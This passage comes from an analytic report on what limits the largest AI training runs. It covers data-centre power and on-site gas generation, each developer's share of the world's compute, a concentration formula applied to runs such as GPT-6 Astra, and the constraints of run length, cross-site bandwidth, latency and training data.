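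Local opposition has grown too. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) describes fights over permits and pollution from the dozens of temporary gas turbines that power the Memphis expansion. SpaceXAI had put turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Voters across the US overwhelmingly rejected data centre projects in their communities on 3 November 2026, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026).

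The votes will probably slow the industry by closing some towns to data centres, without setting a national limit. Days before the election, Musk announced two more data centres in Southaven, Mississippi. The greater risk for developers is that opponents can contest the most permits on the largest projects, because these need the most land, generation and new power lines.

### Ways round the grid

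The usual answer to a slow grid connection is to generate power on site. Better Data Center Project counts 177 GW of planned gas plants dedicated to data centres. Uptime expects a quarter of planned data centre capacity to be built, and the same share of these gas plants would be about 44 GW. The US has built gas plants on this scale before, adding a net 250 GW between 2000 and 2010, but the new plants also need pipelines and gas.

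Most large users still treat on-site generation as a supplement. Better Data Center Project estimates that it will supply about 25%, or 2.5 GW, of the power for the sites Anthropic has contracted. About 80% of that capacity is engines and simple-cycle turbines, which waste the heat in their exhaust. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to drive a second turbine and gets more electricity from the same gas, but it takes longer to build, so developers are accepting higher fuel bills and more pollution to get power sooner.

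The Colossus sites show this sequence. Mobile generators arrived at Colossus 1 in June 2024, three months before its first cluster started up, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. Cleanview also lists later power deals by the sites' owner, including about 1.14 GW of rented turbines and an order for 1.9 GW of large permanent ones. At Colossus 2, turbines were connected by October 2025. The large grid connection came 13 months later, when The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported an official connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. Its size is unclear. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that Musk said it adds almost 1 GW, but the TVA has given no figure, and the last approval on record was for more than 100 megawatts.

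Batteries cover short interruptions and smooth the sudden swings in demand that occur when thousands of chips start and stop work together, but they can't add energy over a whole run. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counts 720 Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers, in a satellite image from July 2026.

Flexible load is, in theory, the cheapest option. Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so they have some to spare at other times. A data centre that agrees to cut its use at the peak, or to switch to its own generators and batteries, could connect without waiting for as much new capacity. EPRI advises grid planners to consider this for both training and inference. Pausing a site completely for 100 hours a year would reduce a training run's computing time by only about 1%. However,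 the owner would still be paying for the idle chips, and customers of an inference service may not accept interruptions.

### Will power bind first?

Epoch's 2024 study concluded that power would probably limit training before chip production did. It projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to about 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to other uses and 30 GW to AI. The best-supplied company could put about 8 GW into one run, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. The previous estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents for one run is hard to fit within that supply, because those chips would need around 50 GW in late 2029 if efficiency improves 1.3-fold a year from Colossus 2's current level.

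One argument against power being the first limit is that developers could afford it. By the same study's calculation, paying for gas plants and their running costs would add about 20% to the price of a cluster of H100s. This was projected to reach 40% by 2030, because chips were becoming cheaper per FLOP faster than they were becoming more energy-efficient. That is a lot of money, but a developer already spending tens of billions on chips could pay it.

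Newer figures suggest that generators account for an even smaller share of the cost. When Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power, Epoch estimated its capital cost at $35.8 billion. Gas generators for the whole facility would cost about $2.6 billion, or 7% of the total, at the $2,000 per kilowatt that Anthropic reportedly paid. If the site loses its value evenly over five years, six months without power would waste about $3.6 billion, so even a developer who paid double the usual price for turbines would save money by starting six months earlier.

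This argument works better for one company than for the industry. A rich developer can outbid others for existing turbines and transformers, but developers as a group can't get more of them until manufacturers expand production. Frontier runs could still keep growing for some time after electricity becomes scarce for everyone else, because only the best-supplied company needs to find enough power.

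AI data centre capacity has so far grown faster than in the forecasts that made power look like the tightest limit. Epoch AI's 2024 projection implied about 9.5 GW of IT power for North American AI data centres at the end of 2026. The 99 sites in Epoch's database, most of them in the US, already have 15.7 GW, and in September the database covered less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. EPRI's paper assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, while Epoch later estimated that the chips sold by the end of that year needed about 30 GW. Some of those chips may have been waiting for power, so the second comparison is less certain.

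Individual projects have a mixed record of meeting their schedules. In 2025 OpenAI planned a site at Abilene with 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 2026. The site now has a million H100-equivalents, which is what that many chips would provide. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Meta's Prometheus would reach a million H100-equivalents at the start of October and that a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 990,000 by mid-November. In late November Prometheus had 770,000, and Cedar Rapids was not among the five largest sites. Construction delays, late chips or revised estimates could explain the shortfalls as easily as a lack of electricity.

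On this evidence, a 6 GW run by 2030 looks feasible for a developer willing to pay for its own generation. Power supply has had more effect on where companies build and how much they pollute than on how fast the largest sites grow. A 50 GW run looks harder because it would need more than twice the facility power of all 99 tracked sites combined. At that scale, electricity is still more likely than chip production to be the tighter limit.

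## Concentration: how much of the world's compute goes into one run

Existing chips and power stations could support much larger training runs than any developer has attempted, because one run uses only a small part of them. Concentration, the share of the world's AI computing capacity that goes into a single run, is the product of three other shares:

k = d × r × f

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
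| k | concentration |
| d | one developer's share of the world's AI computing capacity |
| r | the part of the developer's capacity that does research and training, while the rest serves customers |
| f | the part of the research and training capacity that goes into one final run |

If a developer has 10% of the world's compute capacity, gives half of that to research and training, and puts a fifth of that half into one run, the run's concentration is 1%.

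### Each developer's share

Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The range depends mostly on how much compute was working. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but data centres need time to install them. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and if it takes two, about 12 million. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks later that year, which supports the 16 million figure. However, Nvidia may record a sale well before a cloud company receives the chips, which would make the delay between sale and use longer.

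Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) followed in September with estimates for five developers. The last column shows each median divided by 16 million.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of working compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
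| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five had about 38%, which is consistent with Josh You's judgement that they probably had less than half. If only 12 million chips were running, the same medians would add up to 51%. The rest of the world's AI chips run smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image and video generators, and the recommendation systems that choose posts and adverts.

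The OpenAI figure is among the better ones because the company disclosed its data centre power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how this power is converted into a number of chips. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that each year's new power went to Nvidia's chip generations in the proportions Nvidia sold them. Epoch also assigns a 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power, which would lower the result. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the rental price of chips gives 1.64 million, very close to the power-based figure. Both calculations probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add as much as 25%.

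The Anthropic figure has a weaker basis. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it rents many cheaper Amazon and Google chips, but OpenAI is also a rival and not a neutral source. For Google and Meta, outsiders know roughly how many chips each company owns but not how many its AI lab gets. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and around half of its capacity went to its cloud business.

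### The leaders' share is rising

Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity, because the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. OpenAI probably didn't pay that increase on everything it rented, since long contracts fix most of its prices. If it had, its capacity would have grown more slowly than the world's.

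Power gives a more direct measure. Anthropic's capacity grows from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information. Josh You cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If everything the two companies added was as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, they would together have about 11.5 million H100-equivalents. The sales trend described earlier implies about 45 million running worldwide by then, so their combined share would have risen from 18% to about a quarter in one year.

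Some of this growth comes from chips that other companies already had. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equaled a quarter of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, and renting it required no new chips or power.

Financing does not yet seem to be limiting the leading companies. Epoch AI (2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute growth.

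### Research and training against inference

Developers don't publish how they divide their chips, but spending figures give a rough idea. The figures for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. OpenAI's are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of research spending and the company's reported cloud bills.

| Developer and period | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Research and training share |
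|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $2 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $7 billion | about 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts when they went public. The Anthropic row relies on press reports, and Epoch calculated Anthropic's inference cost from revenue and gross margin. OpenAI's research figure for 2025 was a projection, although Epoch's later work also describes that year's split as roughly even.

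As OpenAI gained customers, the share of its compute that went to research fell by about a quarter, but its spending on research compute nearly doubled. Inference therefore competes with training for chips, but revenue from inference also pays for more of them. A developer that splits its chips evenly between inference and research and training would double its research and training capacity by moving all its inference chips to that work, but it would lose most of its income.

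The competition has intensified in 2026. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens from AI models was growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. These growth rates don't show whether a shortage already exists. Estimated demand was 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone could supply between 500 million and 20 billion, depending mostly on how much text the model had to read for each request. Smaller models that do the same work could meet much of the growth in demand.

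Developers' behaviour is better evidence of a shortage. Anthropic has cut usage quotas at peak hours and rewarded customers for using its models at other times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that a severe compute shortage led the company to cancel Sora, its video generator, and concentrate on other work. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion during the year and that this would still not meet demand.

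Specialised hardware may make the division of compute between training and inference harder to change. OpenAI's finance chief explains in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) that training a model and serving a fast agent place different demands on equipment. OpenAI plans to start using its own inference chip, Jalapeño, by the end of 2026. In OpenAI's tests, the chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as the commercial systems it was compared with. A developer can move a general-purpose chip from serving customers to a training run, but may not be able to do the same with a chip designed only for inference. As such chips spread, more of the world's stock will be unavailable for training.

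### Experiments against the final run

OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other research rather than final training runs, which is consistent with the earlier figure of less than a quarter for the final run. No equally detailed breakdown exists for 2026.

These figures are shares of a budget, whereas concentration is the share of chips a run uses while it lasts. A run that occupies 40% of a developer's research chips for six months uses only 20% of the year's research compute. A run with a low share of the budget can therefore still take up much of the company's capacity while it is under way.

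Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Josh You's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. You thought this would be "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed those GPUs to serve customers and run experiments. By one estimate, inference took 44% of OpenAI's compute, so the run would have left very little for other research.

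### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI trained a model of about that size in 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came from the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman told Stratechery that it was OpenAI's first run on that many GPUs.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the type of chip in a post on X, where he wrote that OpenAI had used "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". He must have meant 100,000 GPUs in racks of this type. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, they come to about 250,000 H100-equivalents. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports the figure as 100,000 server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so that would be 7.2 million GPUs, or about 18 million H100-equivalents,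 which is nearly 18 times the present capacity of the Stargate site in Abilene.

Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) reports training compute of almost 1e27 operations, a figure from a New York Times graphic by Aatish Bhatia that used Epoch AI's estimates. This is compatible with the figure of 250,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, that many would perform 1e27 operations in about 58 days in 8-bit arithmetic or about 116 days in 16-bit, both normal lengths for a frontier run. However, Epoch may have used the number of GPUs to make its estimate, so the agreement may not be an independent check.

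OpenAI has not said when the run took place. The three rough shares below assume it was around the middle of 2026. OpenAI's capacity is interpolated between the estimates for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, and the research share is the 2025 figure.

| Share | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's part of the world's working compute (d) | 3.3 of 27 million | 12% |
| Part for research and training (r) | 2025 split | 50% |
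| Part of that for Astra (f) | 0.25 of 1.65 million | 15% |
| Concentration (k) | 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.15 | 0.9% |

Astra occupied about 8% of OpenAI's chips and, at either of the run lengths above, used only 1% to 2% of the company's compute for the year. A run of this size would have tied up half of OpenAI's GPUs in early 2025, but the company's supply of chips grew over the next 18 months or so.

Other large runs since 2024 have used similar shares of the world's compute. These shares are calculated from all chips sold, because no estimate of working chips covers the earlier dates. Grok 3 is assumed to have used all 100,000 H100s that Colossus 1 had in September 2024.

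| Run | H100-equivalents | World stock | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,000 | 1.5–3.5 million | 0.5–1% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | up to 100,000 | 6.9 million | up to 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | more than 250,000 | 21–35 million | about 0.7–1.2% |

These three runs show no sign that concentration has risen, but they are too few to establish a trend, and Llama 3.1 was, at most, only slightly larger than any other run of its time. Between Llama 3.1 and Astra, training compute grew about 25-fold and the number of H100-equivalents in the run grew about 16-fold. Growth in the world's stock of chips can account for all of the 16-fold increase.

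### The gap between 1% and 26%

Epoch's 2024 study allowed the best-supplied developer 26% of AI computing capacity for a single run, about 28 times Astra's share. To close the gap, OpenAI would have had to roughly double its share of the world's compute, double its research capacity again by no longer serving customers, and give the run a share of its research chips about six and a half times as large. Most of the gap therefore comes from OpenAI's use of its research chips for other projects.

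A 26% share is realistic for what one company owns, since Google owns about that much. It is much too high for what a company would put into one run under present conditions, because Google would have to turn away its cloud customers, switch off its recommendation systems and halt DeepMind's other research. The 2024 estimate is best read as the most a company could physically commit if it valued one run above everything else its chips were doing.

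Developers stay well below the ceiling mainly because they need compute for experiments. Experiments show which methods work before a developer commits months of compute to them, and they produce many of the gains in algorithmic efficiency. Moving chips from experiments to the next training run would give that run more raw compute but might make each operation less effective. Forecasting a sharp rise in concentration with no change in the trend in algorithmic efficiency means assuming that the displaced experiments would have contributed nothing to that trend.

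The size of individual sites also limits concentration, because chips at one site are easier to combine. If the trend continues, the world will have 57 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Colossus 2, the largest site, has about 2.6% of that number, so a run on 26% would need to combine ten sites of its size. A smaller increase would be much easier. PC Gamer reports that 400,000 GPUs are due to come online for OpenAI's next models. If these are also Grace Blackwell chips, a run on all of them would use about a million H100-equivalents, which is four times as many as Astra used and about 2% of the world's stock.

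### A gain that can happen only once

The world's stock of chips can keep growing for as long as factories produce more than data centres retire, but the share used by one training run can't pass 100%. If that share rose from 1% to 26% over four years, it would multiply training compute by about 2.3 a year. Over eight years, the same rise would multiply it by 1.5 a year. In both cases the contribution would then stop, and any further growth in training compute would have to come from elsewhere. Forecasters who treat a period of rising concentration as a permanent trend will overestimate training compute after that period ends.

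In Josh You's illustration, the two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third a year, doubling in two and a half years and passing 80% within five. If the five developers in the September estimates all grew at this pace from their combined 38%, they would hold all of the world's compute in a little over three years. After that, their combined compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

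Current plans point to a slower rise. According to figures in Parekh's newsletter, Anthropic would reach 9.5 gigawatts in 2027 (1.9-fold growth) and more than 15 in 2028 (about 1.6-fold). Even if its chips did a third more arithmetic per watt each year, Anthropic's computing capacity would grow about 2.5-fold in 2027, no faster than world sales have been growing, and more slowly in 2028. OpenAI's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its share would probably still rise a little. Plans for 2028 are more likely to grow than shrink because companies keep signing new contracts, but current plans don't support extrapolating the 2025 growth rates.

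Developers' shares of the world's compute and the size of the total stock also affect each other. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter. Orders of this size give chip makers a reason to expand. The more of the market these companies take, the more the growth of the total stock depends on their revenue, so a forecaster can't choose growth rates for the shares and the stock separately.

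### The United States and China

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in early 2025 and China about 15%. The dataset covers only a small part of existing capacity, so the true shares could be quite different. All five developers in Epoch's estimates are American.

The gap between individual companies is larger when measured by spending. At the rates in their accounts, Z.ai would have spent about $370 million on research and training compute in 2025 and MiniMax about $190 million, or 9% and 5% of what Anthropic spent. Both are much smaller than Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba. But Epoch AI also found that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have less income to spend on catching up.

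A country's share of the world's compute doesn't directly limit the size of one run, because no country pools its chips. If China had 15% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, it had about 3 million H100-equivalents, or about 12 times what Astra used. A Chinese company with a tenth of those chips would have needed roughly 80% of them to match Astra's hardware, while OpenAI needed about 8% of its own.

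## How much compute a single run can use: time, distance, latency and data

A developer with enough chips and power still can't make a training run as large as it likes. A long run falls behind newer methods, the chips have to exchange results, some calculations must happen in order, and the model needs enough data to learn from.

### Time

Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). This growth is limited because runs that start later can use better chips and methods.

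Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* turned this into a simple model. A developer must finish by a fixed date and chooses when to start. Let g be the yearly rate at which hardware and algorithms together improve. A run that lasts d years and ends on the deadline then has effective compute proportional to

d × e^(−g × d)

The first factor rises because a longer run does more work, and the second falls because it starts with older technology. The product is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch assumes algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). Algorithmic progress accounts for most of g. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* calculates that the limit would be 42.6 months with hardware progress alone.

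Effective compute falls gradually as a run gets shorter or longer than 8.6 months. By the same formula, a 12-month run gets 94% as much effective compute as an 8.6-month run with the same deadline, and a 100-day run gets 71%. A two-year run gets only 46%, although it performs far more raw FLOP.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Longest Training Run* objected that developers regularly save their runs and can resume them on better hardware or with a better learning method. Epoch partly accepts this, and its newer estimate assumes that developers can add chips midway. Switching to a new model design is harder because the saved parameters fit the old one. A reply published with *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* defends an upper bound of about a year, but says that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release.

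If the trend continued, training runs would reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Annual growth in training compute would then fall by a factor of 1.4, from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold, if nothing else changed. By the end of 2030, runs would use about 3.4 times less compute than the old trend implies.

Run length may already have stopped growing. On trend, a run in mid-2026 would have lasted about six and a half months, but the estimates for GPT-6 Astra suggest two to four months. If Astra is typical, developers could still get a one-time increase in compute of 2 to 4.5 times by training for longer.

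### Distance

In each training step, the chips use one batch of text to calculate how every parameter should change (the gradient). *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide this work.

| Method | What the chips divide | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | the batch | gradients for all parameters, once a step |
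| Tensor parallelism | the calculations inside each layer | partial results, in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | the model's layers | the output of one group of layers, for the next |
| Expert parallelism | the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model | the data for each token, sent to its expert |

Large runs combine these methods, but they all give each chip a smaller piece of work as the number of chips grows, which is inefficient. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so it needs matrices of roughly 900 by 900 numbers to stay busy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that, in a three-month run with most 2024 technology, data movement starts to reduce utilisation at about 1e28 FLOP. They find that the fastest specialised connections raise this threshold to about 1e30, and that no three-month run could exceed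 1e31. Astra used almost 1e27. The racks of 72 linked chips that OpenAI used have probably raised the 1e28 threshold, since the H100 servers of 2024 linked only eight.

Data parallelism is the easiest method to use between sites because it needs only one exchange per step. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings this way, and Nvidia tested a similar method with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a much larger case, a 5e28 FLOP run over 100 days at 23 sites, joined by 4,800 km of fibre:

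1. The model learns from 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which takes 1.8 million steps. Each step can last 4.8 seconds.
2. To slow training by no more than 5%, the sites must exchange gradients in about a quarter of a second.
3. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network.
4. The model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, sending the gradients takes about 0.19 seconds over a link of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second.

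The exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, just within the target. Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. In 2024 it had estimated that links of 4 to 20 petabits a second would be achievable by 2030 and would support runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

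Epoch still expects companies to prefer single campuses, because a network of sites needs more permits and engineering work and has more points of failure. Distant sites become attractive when no single location has enough power.

### Synchronising less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, needs far less bandwidth. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, perhaps 100, before the sites share results. They average the changes to their copies and treat that average as one large gradient. Sharing results every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 100. A later version sends the model in fragments while training continues, so the chips are rarely idle.

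*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also lets sites train at different speeds. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and leaves out any site that has failed. This matters for very large runs, because if each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In a simulation of that case, eight decoupled groups kept 88% of capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue without the failed chips. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives a figure of 27% for conventional training that has to stop at each failure.

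The announcement also reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a serious project would install more bandwidth. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) loosens the method further by letting the copies of the model differ slightly after each exchange.

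How much efficiency these methods lose is unsettled. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites results in which splitting a DiLoCo run among eight groups was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, a 5-billion-parameter model trained in eight groups averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for ordinary training, and was level on images. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Douillard and colleagues also found that giving a smaller model five times as much data raised its average text score by only 2.7 points. A 1.5-fold loss of compute might therefore lower the score by about 0.7 points, which is too small a difference for benchmark averages to detect reliably.

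*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), the largest published training run over the ordinary internet, used about 5e23 FLOP, roughly one two-thousandth of Astra's compute. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s could join, and the run combined the work of up to 20 participants at a time. Participants alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging heavily compressed updates, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, a smaller run from 2024. The finished model beat a 65-billion-parameter model trained on a conventional cluster on three of seven benchmarks, but the two developers used different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the training method.

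A company that can lay its own fibre gains little from saving bandwidth. It probably gains more from tolerating failures and from being able to use spare chips of different generations, wherever they are.

### Latency

Some steps in training have to happen in sequence. The forward pass runs each batch through the model's layers one at a time to produce predictions, and the backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to calculate the gradient. The next batch can't start until the gradient has been used to update the parameters. Adding chips speeds up each layer only to a point, because starting a calculation and sharing its result both involve a fixed delay, called latency.

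Epoch AI used these delays to estimate the largest run that could finish in nine months. The number of layers in step 5 is calculated from Epoch's other figures.

1. On eight closely linked chips, one matrix multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, of which 4.5 go on starting it and 9.2 on sharing the result.
2. Each layer needs four multiplications in the forward pass and takes about as long again in the backward pass. The minimum is therefore 8 × 13.7, or 110 microseconds per layer. Epoch assumed 120.
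3. Under the Chinchilla rule, from a 2022 DeepMind study, a model learns most efficiently from about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 700 trillion parameters needs 1.4e16 tokens, which makes a run of about 6e31 FLOP.
4. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the run takes about 230 million steps. Nine months is 24 million seconds, which leaves 0.1 seconds per step.
5. At 120 microseconds per layer, 0.1 seconds is enough for about 850 layers.

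A larger model would need more layers and more steps, so it couldn't finish training in time however many chips the developer had. A real cluster must also pass results between servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the cap to 7e30 FLOP. Epoch estimated a range of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP after allowing for larger batches in larger models.

The obvious remedy is a bigger batch, because doubling the batch halves the number of steps. But a batch is only a sample of the data, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the best direction. Larger batches average out the noise until there is little left to remove. In a standard approximation, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the progress from one step is proportional to

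1 / (1 + B/b)

where b is the batch size and B is the critical batch size. When b is a tenth of B, doubling the batch gives 1.8 times as much progress per step. When b equals B, doubling it gives only a third more progress for twice the compute.

Nobody knows how large B will be for future models. Epoch's 60 million tokens was a rumoured figure for GPT-4, while the 1.1 billion in its 23-site example is extrapolated from newer experiments, which suggest that B grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. Using 1.1 billion in the latency calculation would raise the 7e30 cap about 80-fold. That makes Epoch's 2024 range look cautious, although the extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments.

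### Data

Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 1e29 FLOP would need about 580 trillion tokens of training data, and a run of 1e30 FLOP would need about 1,800 trillion. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, enough for a run of 8e28 FLOP. The largest known training sets at the time had about 15 trillion tokens.

Epoch's full range for 2030 is 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP, and most of its width comes from assumptions about what counts as useful data. Images and video might add 400 trillion tokens, if each image or second of video counts as 22 tokens. The upper end of the range assumes that a stock of 6,000 trillion text and visual tokens doubles by 2030, that 80% is discarded as poor quality, and that the model trains on the rest ten times. Repetition alone raises the limit 100-fold, because the compute a dataset can support grows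 with the square of its size. That increase is generous, since a model learns less from text it has already seen several times.

Mixture-of-experts models need more data than the rule suggests, because they use less compute per token. Epoch's later 23-site example uses 2,000 trillion tokens for 5e28 FLOP, which is five times what the rule gives and four times the text on the indexed web. At the same ratio of tokens to active parameters, one pass through the indexed web's text would support a run of about 3e27 FLOP, roughly three times Astra's size. Developers can use more parameters and fewer tokens instead, but they lose some efficiency.

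They can also generate data with existing models. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with code that must pass a test. Epoch estimated that generating a whole training set could take as much compute as the training itself, which would double the total. Faulty checks let errors through, and models trained mostly on other models' output may get worse, so synthetic data is more dependable for mathematics and programming than for subjects without clear answers.

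### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning loosens the limits on distance and data. Because the model learns from its own scored attempts, the developer needs problems with checkable answers instead of trillions of tokens of existing text.

Different sites can generate attempts without exchanging gradients. Each needs a recent copy of the model and sends back only text and scores. The copy can be slightly out of date, often by two to five updates, so a site can keep working while the next copy arrives. Sending the 72-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter would take about ten minutes over a 1-terabit-per-second link, which has a six-thousandth of the bandwidth in Epoch's pre-training example.

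Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, tested this with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines contributed, and generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. The updates still need closely linked chips, but these can all be at one site. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally, so even a specialist in distributed training may find one cluster more convenient.

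Reinforcement learning adds another delay because a model writes each attempt one token at a time. If attempts took an hour and every update waited for new ones, a 90-day run would have time for only 2,160 updates. Using slightly outdated copies of the model to generate attempts helps here too, because several rounds can overlap.

### Which limits matter below 1e30 FLOP

Time matters most, because it affects runs of every size. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, a 1e30 FLOP run needs about 53 million H100-equivalents for nine months, or 160 million for three.

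Fresh web text will run out well before training runs reach 1e30 FLOP, so developers will depend on repeated text, images and video, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. These can probably supply enough training material, but its quality is uncertain, and the model may gain less from each FLOP.

Moving data between chips and sites ranks third. It will reduce utilisation somewhat and require a lot of engineering, but the fibre is cheap compared with the data centres.

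Latency is the least pressing constraint, for long runs at least. Epoch's range for the largest run that latency allows starts at 3e30 FLOP, assuming nine months of training. With three months, the same calculation lowers the bottom of the range to about 3e29, while Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect latency to start hurting three-month runs at about 1e30. A developer who shortens a run to release a model sooner needs more chips for the same compute, must move more data between them each second, and has less time for the steps that can't happen in parallel.

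## Algorithmic efficiency: how it is defined and measured

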